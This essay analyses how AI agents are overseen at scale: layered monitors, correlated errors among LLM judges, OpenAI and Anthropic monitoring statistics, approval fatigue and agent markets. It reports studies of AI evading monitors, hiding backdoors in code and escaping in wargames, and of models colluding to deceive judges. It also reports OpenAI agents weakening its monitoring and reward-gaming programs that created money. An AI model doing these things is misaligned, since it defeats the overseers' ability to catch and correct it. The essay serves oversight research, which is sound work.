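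Long chains also risk spreading errors, because an agent that accepts an instruction merely because it breaks no explicit rule may pass on a small misunderstanding, and so may every agent after it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous in context. They also suggest dividing a task until each piece is small enough for someone to verify. This suits code with automated tests, but it can hide a harm that arises only when the pieces are combined, as with the deleted backups and the postponed backup system.

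*Intelligent AI Delegation* identifies the quantities that matter but doesn't measure them. It says that establishing the limit for human experts is crucial, but gives no number. To use Williamson's formula for AI agents, someone would have to measure how α changes as one person or monitor takes on 10, 100 or 1,000 agents. Until then, the 66% and 81% in the example show only how the losses multiply.

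### Relaying reports and checking again

Extra layers of monitors can lose information about harmful actions or catch more of them, depending on whether each layer reads the trajectories itself. Suppose there are three monitors, and each catches 90% of the harmful actions in the trajectories it reads. In a hierarchy like Williamson's, only the lowest monitor reads the trajectories. The others read reports from below, and each report loses 10% of the harmful actions caught so far, so the top monitor learns of 73% of all harmful actions. If all three monitors read the trajectories and any of them can raise the alarm, a harmful action goes unnoticed only if all three miss it. With independent errors, that happens to 0.1% of harmful actions.

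Extra layers therefore reduce what the top supervisor learns when each layer only relays information, and increase it when each layer repeats the check. The 0.1% figure is reason for optimism about oversight by many AI monitors, since the computing power for another check is fairly cheap. But the figure holds only if the monitors' errors are unrelated.

### A chain of ever stronger overseers

Engineers may also need layers of supervisors because no trusted overseer is as capable as the system it must oversee. One proposal is for a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calculates how well this might work.

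Engels and colleagues treated oversight as a game between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" that tries to evade it. Language models played both roles and received a rating for each on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point advantage means winning ten games for every one lost. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from a public website where users vote for the better of two answers. The researchers expected skill at a game to be flat for models too weak to play it, then to rise with general ability, and to level off once a model played perfectly.

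A chain succeeds only if the Guard wins at every step, so its success rate is the product of the rates for the individual steps. Suppose skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and the game favours the Guard by 600 points when both sides are equally able. A Houdini 1,000 points above the Guard has a 400-point advantage, and the Guard wins only 9% of the time. If the same gap is split into five steps of 200 points, the Guard has a 400-point advantage at each step and wins 91% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 62% of the time.

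If the game favours neither side, the same five steps succeed 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a single step. A chain therefore helps only where detection is easier than evasion. Computer-checked proofs are an extreme case of this.

The four games that Engels and colleagues studied were much less favourable. The table's last column gives the calculated success rate for the best chain when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

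| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Best chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one secret killer among them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector must spot a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
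| Wargames | A monitor must stop a fictional AI from escaping | Monitors improve, the escaping AI hardly does | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In Backdoor Code, more capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, but a working backdoor from a strong model was no harder to spot than one from a weak model. The programs were short, while a real attacker could spread a backdoor over many files.

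Engels and colleagues ran only single games and calculated the results for chains, assuming that the trends continue in a straight line and that a failure at one step doesn't affect the others. They also assumed that a model which has been successfully overseen can be trusted to oversee the next. They note that two advanced models in a debate might cooperate to deceive the judge. This would be another form of Tirole's problem.

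The games took place between February and April 2025, and the strongest player was a version of GPT-4o. Models have advanced so much since then that the percentages are a poor guide to current oversight. The rates for a 400-point gap will have risen if Guards have improved faster than Houdinis, and may have fallen otherwise. The formula for a chain doesn't depend on the models' age, so anyone can use it with new results.

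Engels and colleagues also considered repeated oversight. If a company must pass such a test every month, and each test carries a 1% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control falls to half after 69 months. A method that works 99% of the time may therefore be too unreliable for regular use.

### AI judges that favour similar models

Multiplying success or failure rates is simplest when errors are unrelated, and a lot of evidence shows that the errors of language models are not. One of the most thorough studies is *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues. They first needed a measure of similarity that accounts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. An older measure therefore compares the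 observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the measure would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to take into account how confident each model is in each answer.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The bias remained after they adjusted for accuracy.

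This has much the same effect as the collusion in Tirole's model, but without a bribe or any intention to deceive. Keeping the two parties apart wouldn't help, because the judge accepts mistakes that it would make itself.

An overseer that trains another model also improves it less when the two make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, which raised the stronger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%. The improvement was larger on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes.

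Their most worrying finding is that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in other data. It also found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. A buyer who chooses monitors from two companies may therefore get much less variety than expected.

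Both studies mostly used multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score but unlike an agent's work. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they showed a correlation but didn't establish its cause. Establishing the cause would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

### Nine judges and two votes

More recent studies have tested whether a large panel can make up for shared errors. Kohli (2026) assembled nine models from seven families for *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and asked them, among other things, whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, r, into a number of independent votes with a standard formula for k judges:

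k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation never raises the number above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas unrelated errors would have produced less than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that unrelated errors would imply. The panel did no better than its best member, except on one dataset, where it was better by a negligible 0.2 points.

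Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the judges' errors are better described as minority opinions. The result is therefore less relevant to clear-cut harms, such as a deleted database, than to ambiguous cases, where an overseer would most want a second opinion.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on questions with definite answers. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

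It may be better for an overseer to escalate any question on which the models disagree than to take a majority vote, which discards the right answer when only one model gives it. Escalation would miss only the 1.6% of questions that every model got wrong. But the people at the top would have more questions to review, because 15 models will often disagree over questions that most of them get right.

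*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and focuses on the share of questions that every model gets wrong. No method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on those questions. The share was close to zero on multiple-choice tests, but not on open-ended mathematics and programming. It was also no longer close to zero when the models had to write their own answers to the same science questions they had been given as multiple choice. Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Agents' work is mostly open-ended, so multiple-choice studies probably overstate how useful panels of models would be as monitors.

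### How much a second monitor adds

For two monitors, a formula gives the exact share of harmful actions that both miss. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use it in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim at this rate:

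p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and another misses 5%, then 0.5% get past both when their errors are unrelated. If the weaker monitor also misses everything the better one misses, 5% get past both and the weaker monitor adds nothing. An overseer could therefore know both error rates precisely and still be uncertain by a factor of ten about the share of harmful actions that gets past both monitors.

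Using models from different families did not consistently reduce shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, this would reduce the share that both miss from about 2.9% to 2.2%. In their data, the rate of shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an overseer would do better to test particular pairs than to rely on models being from different families.

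Reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers reduced shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. The improvement came entirely from greater accuracy rather than variety, since the errors were at least as correlated as before.

Measuring shared error normally requires knowing the right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of it without them. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both share an error. An overseer could test a pair of monitors this way by asking each, in separate sessions, whether an action was authorised and whether it was unauthorised.

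The test gives only a minimum estimate of the monitors' error. Two monitors are consistent if both label an action as authorised and neither labels it as unauthorised, even if both are wrong. Training a monitor to be consistent would therefore make the test less informative without necessarily making the monitor more accurate.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Given one such claim and one true claim that both models had accepted, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claims. This fell to about 65% on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a detector could help people decide which unanimous verdicts to check first, but it would be weakest on new kinds of work.

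### A hierarchy of near-copies

A hierarchy made of copies of one model might have very little control loss, because the copies interpret instructions in similar ways. If each layer preserved 99% of the intention, 96% would remain after four layers, compared with 66% in the earlier example. But this similarity also makes repeated checking less useful.

Suppose again that each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. For copies of one model, assume that half of these misses involve actions that every copy misses, and that the other half occur by chance and differ from copy to copy. The table compares these copies with monitors whose errors are unrelated.

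| Monitors that read the trajectory | Missed by all, unrelated errors | Missed by all, copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

If the monitors are copies of one another, the second catches most of the cases the first missed by chance, and the third adds almost nothing. Further copies would still miss the remaining 5%, so the reports reaching the top would be clear and consistent but wrong about the same cases.

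Using different models would lower that 5%, but they still couldn't account for a fact that none of them receives, such as whether a file is the only copy. A program far simpler than any of the monitors would catch that mistake by counting the remaining copies before each deletion. A person who works with the files might catch it too.

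## How OpenAI and Anthropic watch their own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic run thousands of agents on their own systems and use AI monitors to watch them. Both have published figures on how much the monitors read and how few cases reach a person. These figures are the best evidence so far on whether one overseer can supervise a very large number of agents, although each company measured itself and chose what to publish.

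### OpenAI's monitor

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. One of its most capable models, at the time GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads an agent's whole trajectory, including what the agent saw, its written reasoning and the tools it used. The monitor does this within about 30 minutes of the end of a run and assigns a severity level, and more serious cases go to people.

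IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitoring system ran for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, and OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed them. Many came from OpenAI staff deliberately provoking agents to test the system. No real conversation reached the highest alert level, which is for rare and serious behaviour such as an agent coherently pursuing a hidden plan. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from custom or local set-ups, went unmonitored.

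If "tens of millions" means 30 million trajectories and each takes ten minutes to read, reading them all would take 5 million hours, which is full-time work for about 5,700 people over the five months. Spending an hour on each of the 1,000 alerts would be full-time work for slightly more than one person over the same period.

The unmonitored 0.1% could be as many as 30,000 of the 30 million trajectories, thirty times the number that people reviewed. These trajectories aren't a random sample, because agents may do their most unusual work in custom set-ups.

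The 30-minute delay also means the monitor can report a harmful action but not prevent it. According to IT Brief Australia, faster checks could eventually happen before an agent acts.

OpenAI's researchers accept that a monitor might cover for an agent that resembles it. They still think their strongest model is the best monitor, because the main fault they see is agents being too eager to finish a task. They also check each trajectory with other monitors, including older models, which should reduce correlated errors.

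### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published its own figures on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) links them to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI developers slow down together. Other companies could then publish the same measurements.

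Three measures of oversight are coverage, the share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor; review latency, how long a review takes; and the escalation rate, how often a case goes further. According to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, about 30,000 agents were active at once in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Coverage was 100%, the system blocked 0.002% of actions, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

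| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Five months, reported in March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Scale | Tens of millions of coding trajectories | About 30,000 agents at once on one platform |
| Coverage | Over 99.9% of internal coding traffic | 100% |
| What the system does | Assigns a severity level after the run | Blocks 0.002% of actions |
| Cases that people review | About 1,000, or 46 a week | About 50 a week |

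A block rate of 0.002% is one action in 50,000. If each of the 30,000 agents took one action a minute around the clock, they would take about 302 million actions a week, and the system would block about 6,000 of them. People would see fewer than 1% of the blocked actions, even if all 50 cases they reviewed were blocks.

The two companies use different units, so the similarity between 46 and 50 cases a week may be a coincidence. It may also reflect how many cases a small team can review, since a company can make its monitor less sensitive until reviewers can keep up with the alerts. At OpenAI's volume of about 1.4 million trajectories a week, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would send reviewers 1,400 false alarms. To stay below 50, the monitor has to raise fewer than one false alarm per 28,000 trajectories, and a monitor that selective will probably miss more real problems.

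These figures show that one company can collect the records of nearly all its agents and have AI read every record. Hayek thought a planning board could do neither for an economy, but OpenAI and Anthropic own the platforms their agents run on. Even a figure of 100% covers only the activity the company knows about.

### How much the monitors miss

The number of alerts is a poor measure of the number of harmful actions, because it also depends on what share of them the monitor catches. Suppose that 500 of OpenAI's 1,000 alerts flagged actions that were actually harmful. If the monitor catches 95% of harmful actions, there were about 526 in total and it missed 26. If it catches 5%, there were 10,000 and it missed 9,500.

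OpenAI offers one piece of evidence on this, which is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. How reassuring that is depends on the number of reports. If the monitor misses a fraction m of such cases, the chance that it catches all of n reports is:

(1 − m)ⁿ

With 20 reports, a monitor that missed 14% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of catching them all. With 100 reports, a monitor that missed 3% would have the same chance. Both calculations apply only to the kinds of faults that employees notice, and both the employees and the monitor are likely to miss subtle ones.

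People could measure the rest with random checks, but if one trajectory in 10,000 contains a fault, they would have to read about 30,000 trajectories to have a 95% chance of finding one fault. At ten minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours.

Planting known faults takes much less work, because the testers already know what the monitor should find. Park writes that outsiders could verify Anthropic's oversight figures if the company published how often its monitors detect known misbehaviour and let independent testers attack the system. But testers can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of.

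Some direct evidence also suggests that AI models read long records badly. The newsletter *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes an investigation in which researchers from Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that study AI risks, used AI agents to analyse other agents' transcripts. The AI readers repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were too confident. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than the one OpenAI's monitor used in March. The monitor's error rate may be lower, because judging one trajectory is easier than piecing together what many agents did. Still, full coverage doesn't guarantee that a monitor understands the records.

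In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened its monitoring. An overseer therefore has to keep checking that its monitors still work.

Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company to verify its safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the value and limits of such access, although it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not how well Anthropic monitors its agents. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose the removal. An outside check on monitoring might similarly give the public its conclusions without most of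 the supporting evidence.

### The people at the end of the funnel

Only about 50 cases a week reach Anthropic's reviewers, but employees who use agents also supervise them throughout the day. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines how this supervision affects their work. According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), the study used personnel records, agents' logs, calendars, internal messages, hiring scorecards and interviews with 17 employees.

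By August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. This counts only interactive agents, which employees start and direct themselves, so the total is probably higher. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to another Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents write. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a blog post by a specialist in software failures, gives the figures for several departments, based on a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

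| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer would need more than ten full-time assistants just to read all this text. Much of it probably doesn't need reading because it records intermediate steps, so the 424-hour estimate overstates the work of supervision. But understanding a page of code takes much longer than reading a page of prose.

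Agents also spend a lot of time waiting. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), *Fortune* reports that waiting for a person takes up 80% of the elapsed time in employees' sessions. A simple model shows what that could mean. Suppose an agent works for w minutes and then waits until its supervisor has spent s minutes on its request. One person can keep this many agents busy:

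1 + w/s

If an agent works for ten minutes between requests and each request takes a minute to answer, one person can keep at most 11 agents working without a wait. Someone who runs 50 needs 50 minutes to answer each one once, so every agent works for ten minutes and waits for 40, or 80% of the time. But a single agent also waits 80% of the time if it works for 12 minutes and its user then goes to lunch for 48. So the figure doesn't show that people are running more agents than they can supervise.

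Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether it matters to the business that agents sit idle. For oversight, waiting can be a good sign, because an agent that stops to ask hasn't yet done anything wrong. But a company that sees waiting as waste may stop its agents from asking.

The agents' requests also lack a common measure of urgency. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would with a bleeding finger. Hochstein relates this to older research on automation, which found that a machine needs information about what its human partner is doing to determine when an interruption is worthwhile. An agent that sees only its own task can't tell how urgent its request is compared with other agents' requests.

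Employees have responded by doing more of what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools to see what agents are doing. Meta-work's share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%, and was highest in the infrastructure department, at 29%. Some employees have set up an agent to sort requests from other agents, or have one agent review another's work. They are building small hierarchies of the kind Garicano studied, in which only exceptions reach the top.

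Employees are also recording more of what they know. *Fortune* quotes the study's finding that private work, in unlogged meetings and direct messages, is "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". Discouraging it makes more local knowledge available to agents and monitors, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig would predict. But some decisions evidently still require people to talk to each other, since the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Part of the increase comes from the company's growth, but meeting time rose by 16% even among technical staff who manage nobody.

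### What one company can show about itself

Anthropic sells the agents it studied, so it had a financial interest in how the study looked. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a *Guardian* article in which outside researchers question the motives behind the study and its framing shortly before an expected stock market listing. A finding that agents produce more than people can read is a warning about oversight, but it also advertises how much the agents can produce.

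The company is also unusual because many of its employees build AI for a living, they have early access to new models, and one of them described an "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. A hospital or an insurer might give its agents less freedom, which could make it easier for people to keep up with them, but it might also have fewer people able to spot an agent's mistakes.

The most useful evidence on quality concerns code. The study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. Agents' code and people's code didn't differ in how often someone later deleted or reversed it. This is somewhat reassuring, but the measure misses faults that nobody has noticed, and the researchers acknowledge that engineers didn't adopt agents at random times. The study also measures how much attention supervision takes, not how many harmful actions it catches, and a company could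 reduce that attention simply by supervising less.

### When approval becomes a habit

The most common form of human supervision is approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued more generally in August 2026 that approving requests over a long period makes people worse overseers. If they are right, asking people to approve more actions could make oversight worse.

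Users approved roughly 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026). This alone proves little, because most requests may have been harmless. A better test is to show people a request they should refuse, which Anthropic did in a trial it published with *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Auto mode replaces most permission requests with an automated check.

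The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, describes the trial in detail. A research supplier recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding tasks. About halfway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command. Nothing dangerous happened if the tester approved it. The automated check then judged the same commands. The testers stopped 13.6% of them, and the automated check stopped 89%. The published counts give the full breakdown:

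| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The automated check alone let 116 commands through. Adding the testers as a second check would have reduced this to 110. The testers were so inattentive that they would have added almost nothing even if their errors were unrelated to those of the automated check.

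Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI agents, emphasises that people's attention declined. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check didn't get worse. This supports Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, but fatigue only partly explains why people approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even when fresh. The trial covered only single sessions, so it can't show whether months of approving commands cause a lasting loss of skill.

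Data from real use point in the same direction as the results from paid testers, who worked in an artificial environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic had a model rate the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Overwriting a temporary file counts as 0, deleting records from a live database as 7, and irreversible damage to a whole company as 10. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't clearly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

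The scale partly solves the problem of finding a common measure, because an overseer can use it to compare a lost database with a leaked file. But the numbers come from someone's judgement about what matters. A hospital using the same scale might think a deleted appointment deserves more than a 7.

People seem to pay more attention when they review a whole plan than when they approve single actions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some of the plan rejections were probably requests for changes unrelated to safety. Still, a plan lets people apply what they know about the project, which is harder with a single command because they often can't see why it matters. An agent may depart from its plan, so someone or something still has to compare the plan with what the agent did.

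### Setting limits in advance

The company Unless instead concludes from the trial that neither people nor machines should judge actions one at a time. Testing against deliberate attacks reduced the automated check's miss rate from 12% to 7%, but the check still misses about one dangerous command in 14. Unless recommends deciding in advance which systems an agent can reach and which actions it can take, enforcing those limits in software, and recording everything. It sells products built this way, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

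Nobody has to monitor fixed limits while the agent works, but whoever sets them has to know beforehand what could go wrong. Hayek thought a central authority would lack this kind of knowledge. The people setting the limits can partly avoid this problem by restricting actions that can't be undone, without predicting exactly how those actions might cause harm.

There may be too many such actions for people to approve each one, so restricting them may require other methods. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public service were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share held for 30,000 agents that each took one action a minute, people would get 240 requests a minute. At ten seconds per request, 40 people would have to be approving them at all times, under the conditions that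 cause approval fatigue.

### How experienced users supervise

The same study contains the best evidence that people do not inevitably become worse supervisors. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between two user messages), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic infers that users move from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

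That reading is plausible and fits the idea that an overseer should save attention for exceptions. But people who stay with the product for 750 sessions may have been better supervisors from the start. More interruptions also don't mean that users caught more harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Claude assigned these categories because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions.

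In that 32% of cases, the user, like Hayek's "man on the spot", knew something about the project that the agent didn't. A central monitor reading the same trajectory would usually lack that context too, so it might not flag an agent that was editing an outdated version of a file.

Agents can also help by stopping on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. This partly answers the objection to Garicano's model that an agent may not know when it is stuck, though Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may still stop at the wrong moments.

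### Ten agents per person

Davenport takes a much stricter view. He thinks a person can follow perhaps ten agents and that large swarms should be banned. The reading times at Anthropic give his view some support, because an engineer who tried to read everything would already be far behind.

Anthropic might almost meet such a limit on average. It has more than 3,500 employees and 30,000 agents on its main platform, which is fewer than nine agents per employee. Some people run far more than that, and the average leaves out other platforms. Still, it suggests that a limit on agents per person could permit most of what now worries people about oversight.

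The right number of agents per person also depends on the work. In the model of waiting agents, if each agent sends a request every hour and each request takes one minute to answer, one person can keep 61 agents busy. If requests come every five minutes and take five minutes to answer, the limit is two. A limit of ten would be too low for the first kind of work and too high for the second.

OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably reply that nobody needs to follow every agent if monitors pick out the few cases that deserve attention. If reviewers get 50 cases a week, the number of agents hardly matters to them. But this depends on the monitors catching the cases that matter, and neither company's figures show how much they miss. Until someone measures that, Davenport's caution is reasonable, even if his number is arbitrary.

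A ban on swarms would also have to define "swarm". A company could divide 1,000 agents into 100 groups of ten and assign a person to each group, but agents in different groups could still interfere with each other unless the company limited what they share.

OpenAI has run 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem, which would have required 1,000 supervisors at ten agents per person. Fewer may be enough if a computer can check the finished proof and the agents can't reach anything outside their own workspace, since they can then do little damage while they search for it. Ten agents with access to a hospital's patient records may need closer supervision than the 10,000 working on the proof.

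## Markets among AI agents: from the Hayek machine to Economy of Minds

OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitors have to read what agents do and judge it. Prices might make some of that work unnecessary. If agents must pay for the chance to act and earn money only when the result is useful, those that do poor work will run out of money, and nobody has to read their trajectories to identify them. The agents' bids determine the prices, unlike in Lange's scheme, where a planning board set them.

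### Programs that pay for the right to act

Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed organising large computing systems as markets in *Markets and Computation* (1988). They argued that economics applies to any system with goals, resources and actions, and that prices could combine many local decisions into sensible behaviour by the whole system.

The computer scientist Eric Baum built such a market in the 1990s and named it the Hayek Machine in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999). *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version, made up of small computer programs that each own some money. Before every step, the programs hold an auction for the sole right to act. Each program estimates the value of the position it could reach and bids that amount, or all its money if it has less. The highest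 bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and makes its moves. It then receives the next winner's bid, plus any reward for solving the problem. Rich programs create altered copies of themselves, and the system removes any program whose money falls below its starting capital.

One test problem was to copy a stack of coloured blocks, with a reward of 10 for a stack of ten. The surviving programs specialised. "Cleaners" took away wrong blocks, "stackers" added right ones, and "closers" declared the job finished. With hypothetical bids, a successful round might look like this:

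| Program | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 2 | 5 from the stacker | 3 |
| Stacker | 5 | 9 from the closer | 4 |
| Closer | 9 | 10 as the reward | 1 |

Suppose a program that does nothing outbids the stacker with a bid of 6. The stacker will still pay only 5 for the same blocks, so the idle program loses 1 each time until it goes broke. A program that knocked blocks over would lose more. A second stacker as good as the first could bid 7 and still earn 2, so competition pushes bids towards what each position is worth. Whoever runs the system only has to check whether the finished stack is right, and the payments assign credit to the programs that earned it.

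The best run solved almost 90% of problems with 200 blocks, using a built-in function for counting correct blocks. Without that function, the system reached about 50 blocks. Competing methods managed eight blocks at most. The system also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

Baum and Durdanovic then deliberately broke the market's rules. When programs could create money, they learned to do so instead of solving problems. When the highest bidder no longer always won, the system never got beyond six blocks. When a tax on computation took too much money out, the economy collapsed into nearly random programs. An overseer who relies on such a market can therefore stop watching the individual programs, but must carefully guard the accounts and the reward.

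### Economy of Minds

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. All the agents run on the same model and differ only in their prompts, which tell them when to take part and what to do. As in Baum's system, the eligible agent with the highest bid acts and pays the agent that acted before it. The first agent pays the house, and the last collects the reward for the task.

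Agents also pay rent from time to time, so an agent that never acts eventually goes bankrupt. The system replaces bankrupt agents with altered copies of the richest agents or with corrected versions of the failed ones. The first time a new agent is eligible, it bids slightly more than its competitors, which guarantees it one trial. Its bid never changes after that.

Fixed bids can still carry information, because agents that bid too much go bankrupt and newcomers outbid those that bid too little. Qi and colleagues proved that if acting in a certain situation is worth 8 and newcomers bid at most 0.5 more than their rivals, the highest surviving bid ends up between 7.5 and 8. The proof assumes that the situation keeps recurring, that its value doesn't change, and that good newcomers keep arriving.

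Economy of Minds tested its system on five kinds of task and usually gave each agent only part of what it needed. In financial research, for example, each agent could use only one of four tools. In mathematics, planners, executors and verifiers could write only short passages. The single agents in the comparison had no such limits.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, using Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run | Single agent: 51.9% |
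| Financial research | 52.5% on average, 65.0% at best | Single agent: 45.0%; debating agents: 50.0% |
| Scientific research | 8.5% on average, 20.0% at best | Self-improving single agent: 1.8% on average, 5.0% at best |
| Chip design (energy used × time taken, lower is better) | 39.3 | Single agent: 43.1; specialised method: 80.2 |
| Cost of moving data between clouds (lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 at best | Self-improving coding agent: 930 |

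The headline figure of 57.0% overstates the mathematics result, because the average run did worse than the single agent. Qi and colleagues also took the single agent's score from published results instead of running the agent themselves. The finance and science tests had only 20 questions each, and in science the society's best run got four right while the single agent's best run got one. The data-transfer result is more impressive, since the society needed 30 rounds of improvement and the coding agent had 300.

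The market as a whole helped, but the auction may not have been the most important part. On financial research questions, removing the auction lowered the average score from 52.5% to 48.0%. Without copies of successful agents, the average fell to 33.5%, and without new variations, it fell to 26.0%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from replacing agents, which an overseer could also do without prices.

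Qi and colleagues also checked whether an agent with all four financial tools would take over. It multiplied briefly and then fell back to one copy, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. They think its prompt had filled with general advice, while the specialists' prompts had become more precise about their own tools. The result fits Hayek's view of local knowledge, but it comes from one experiment with a small population.

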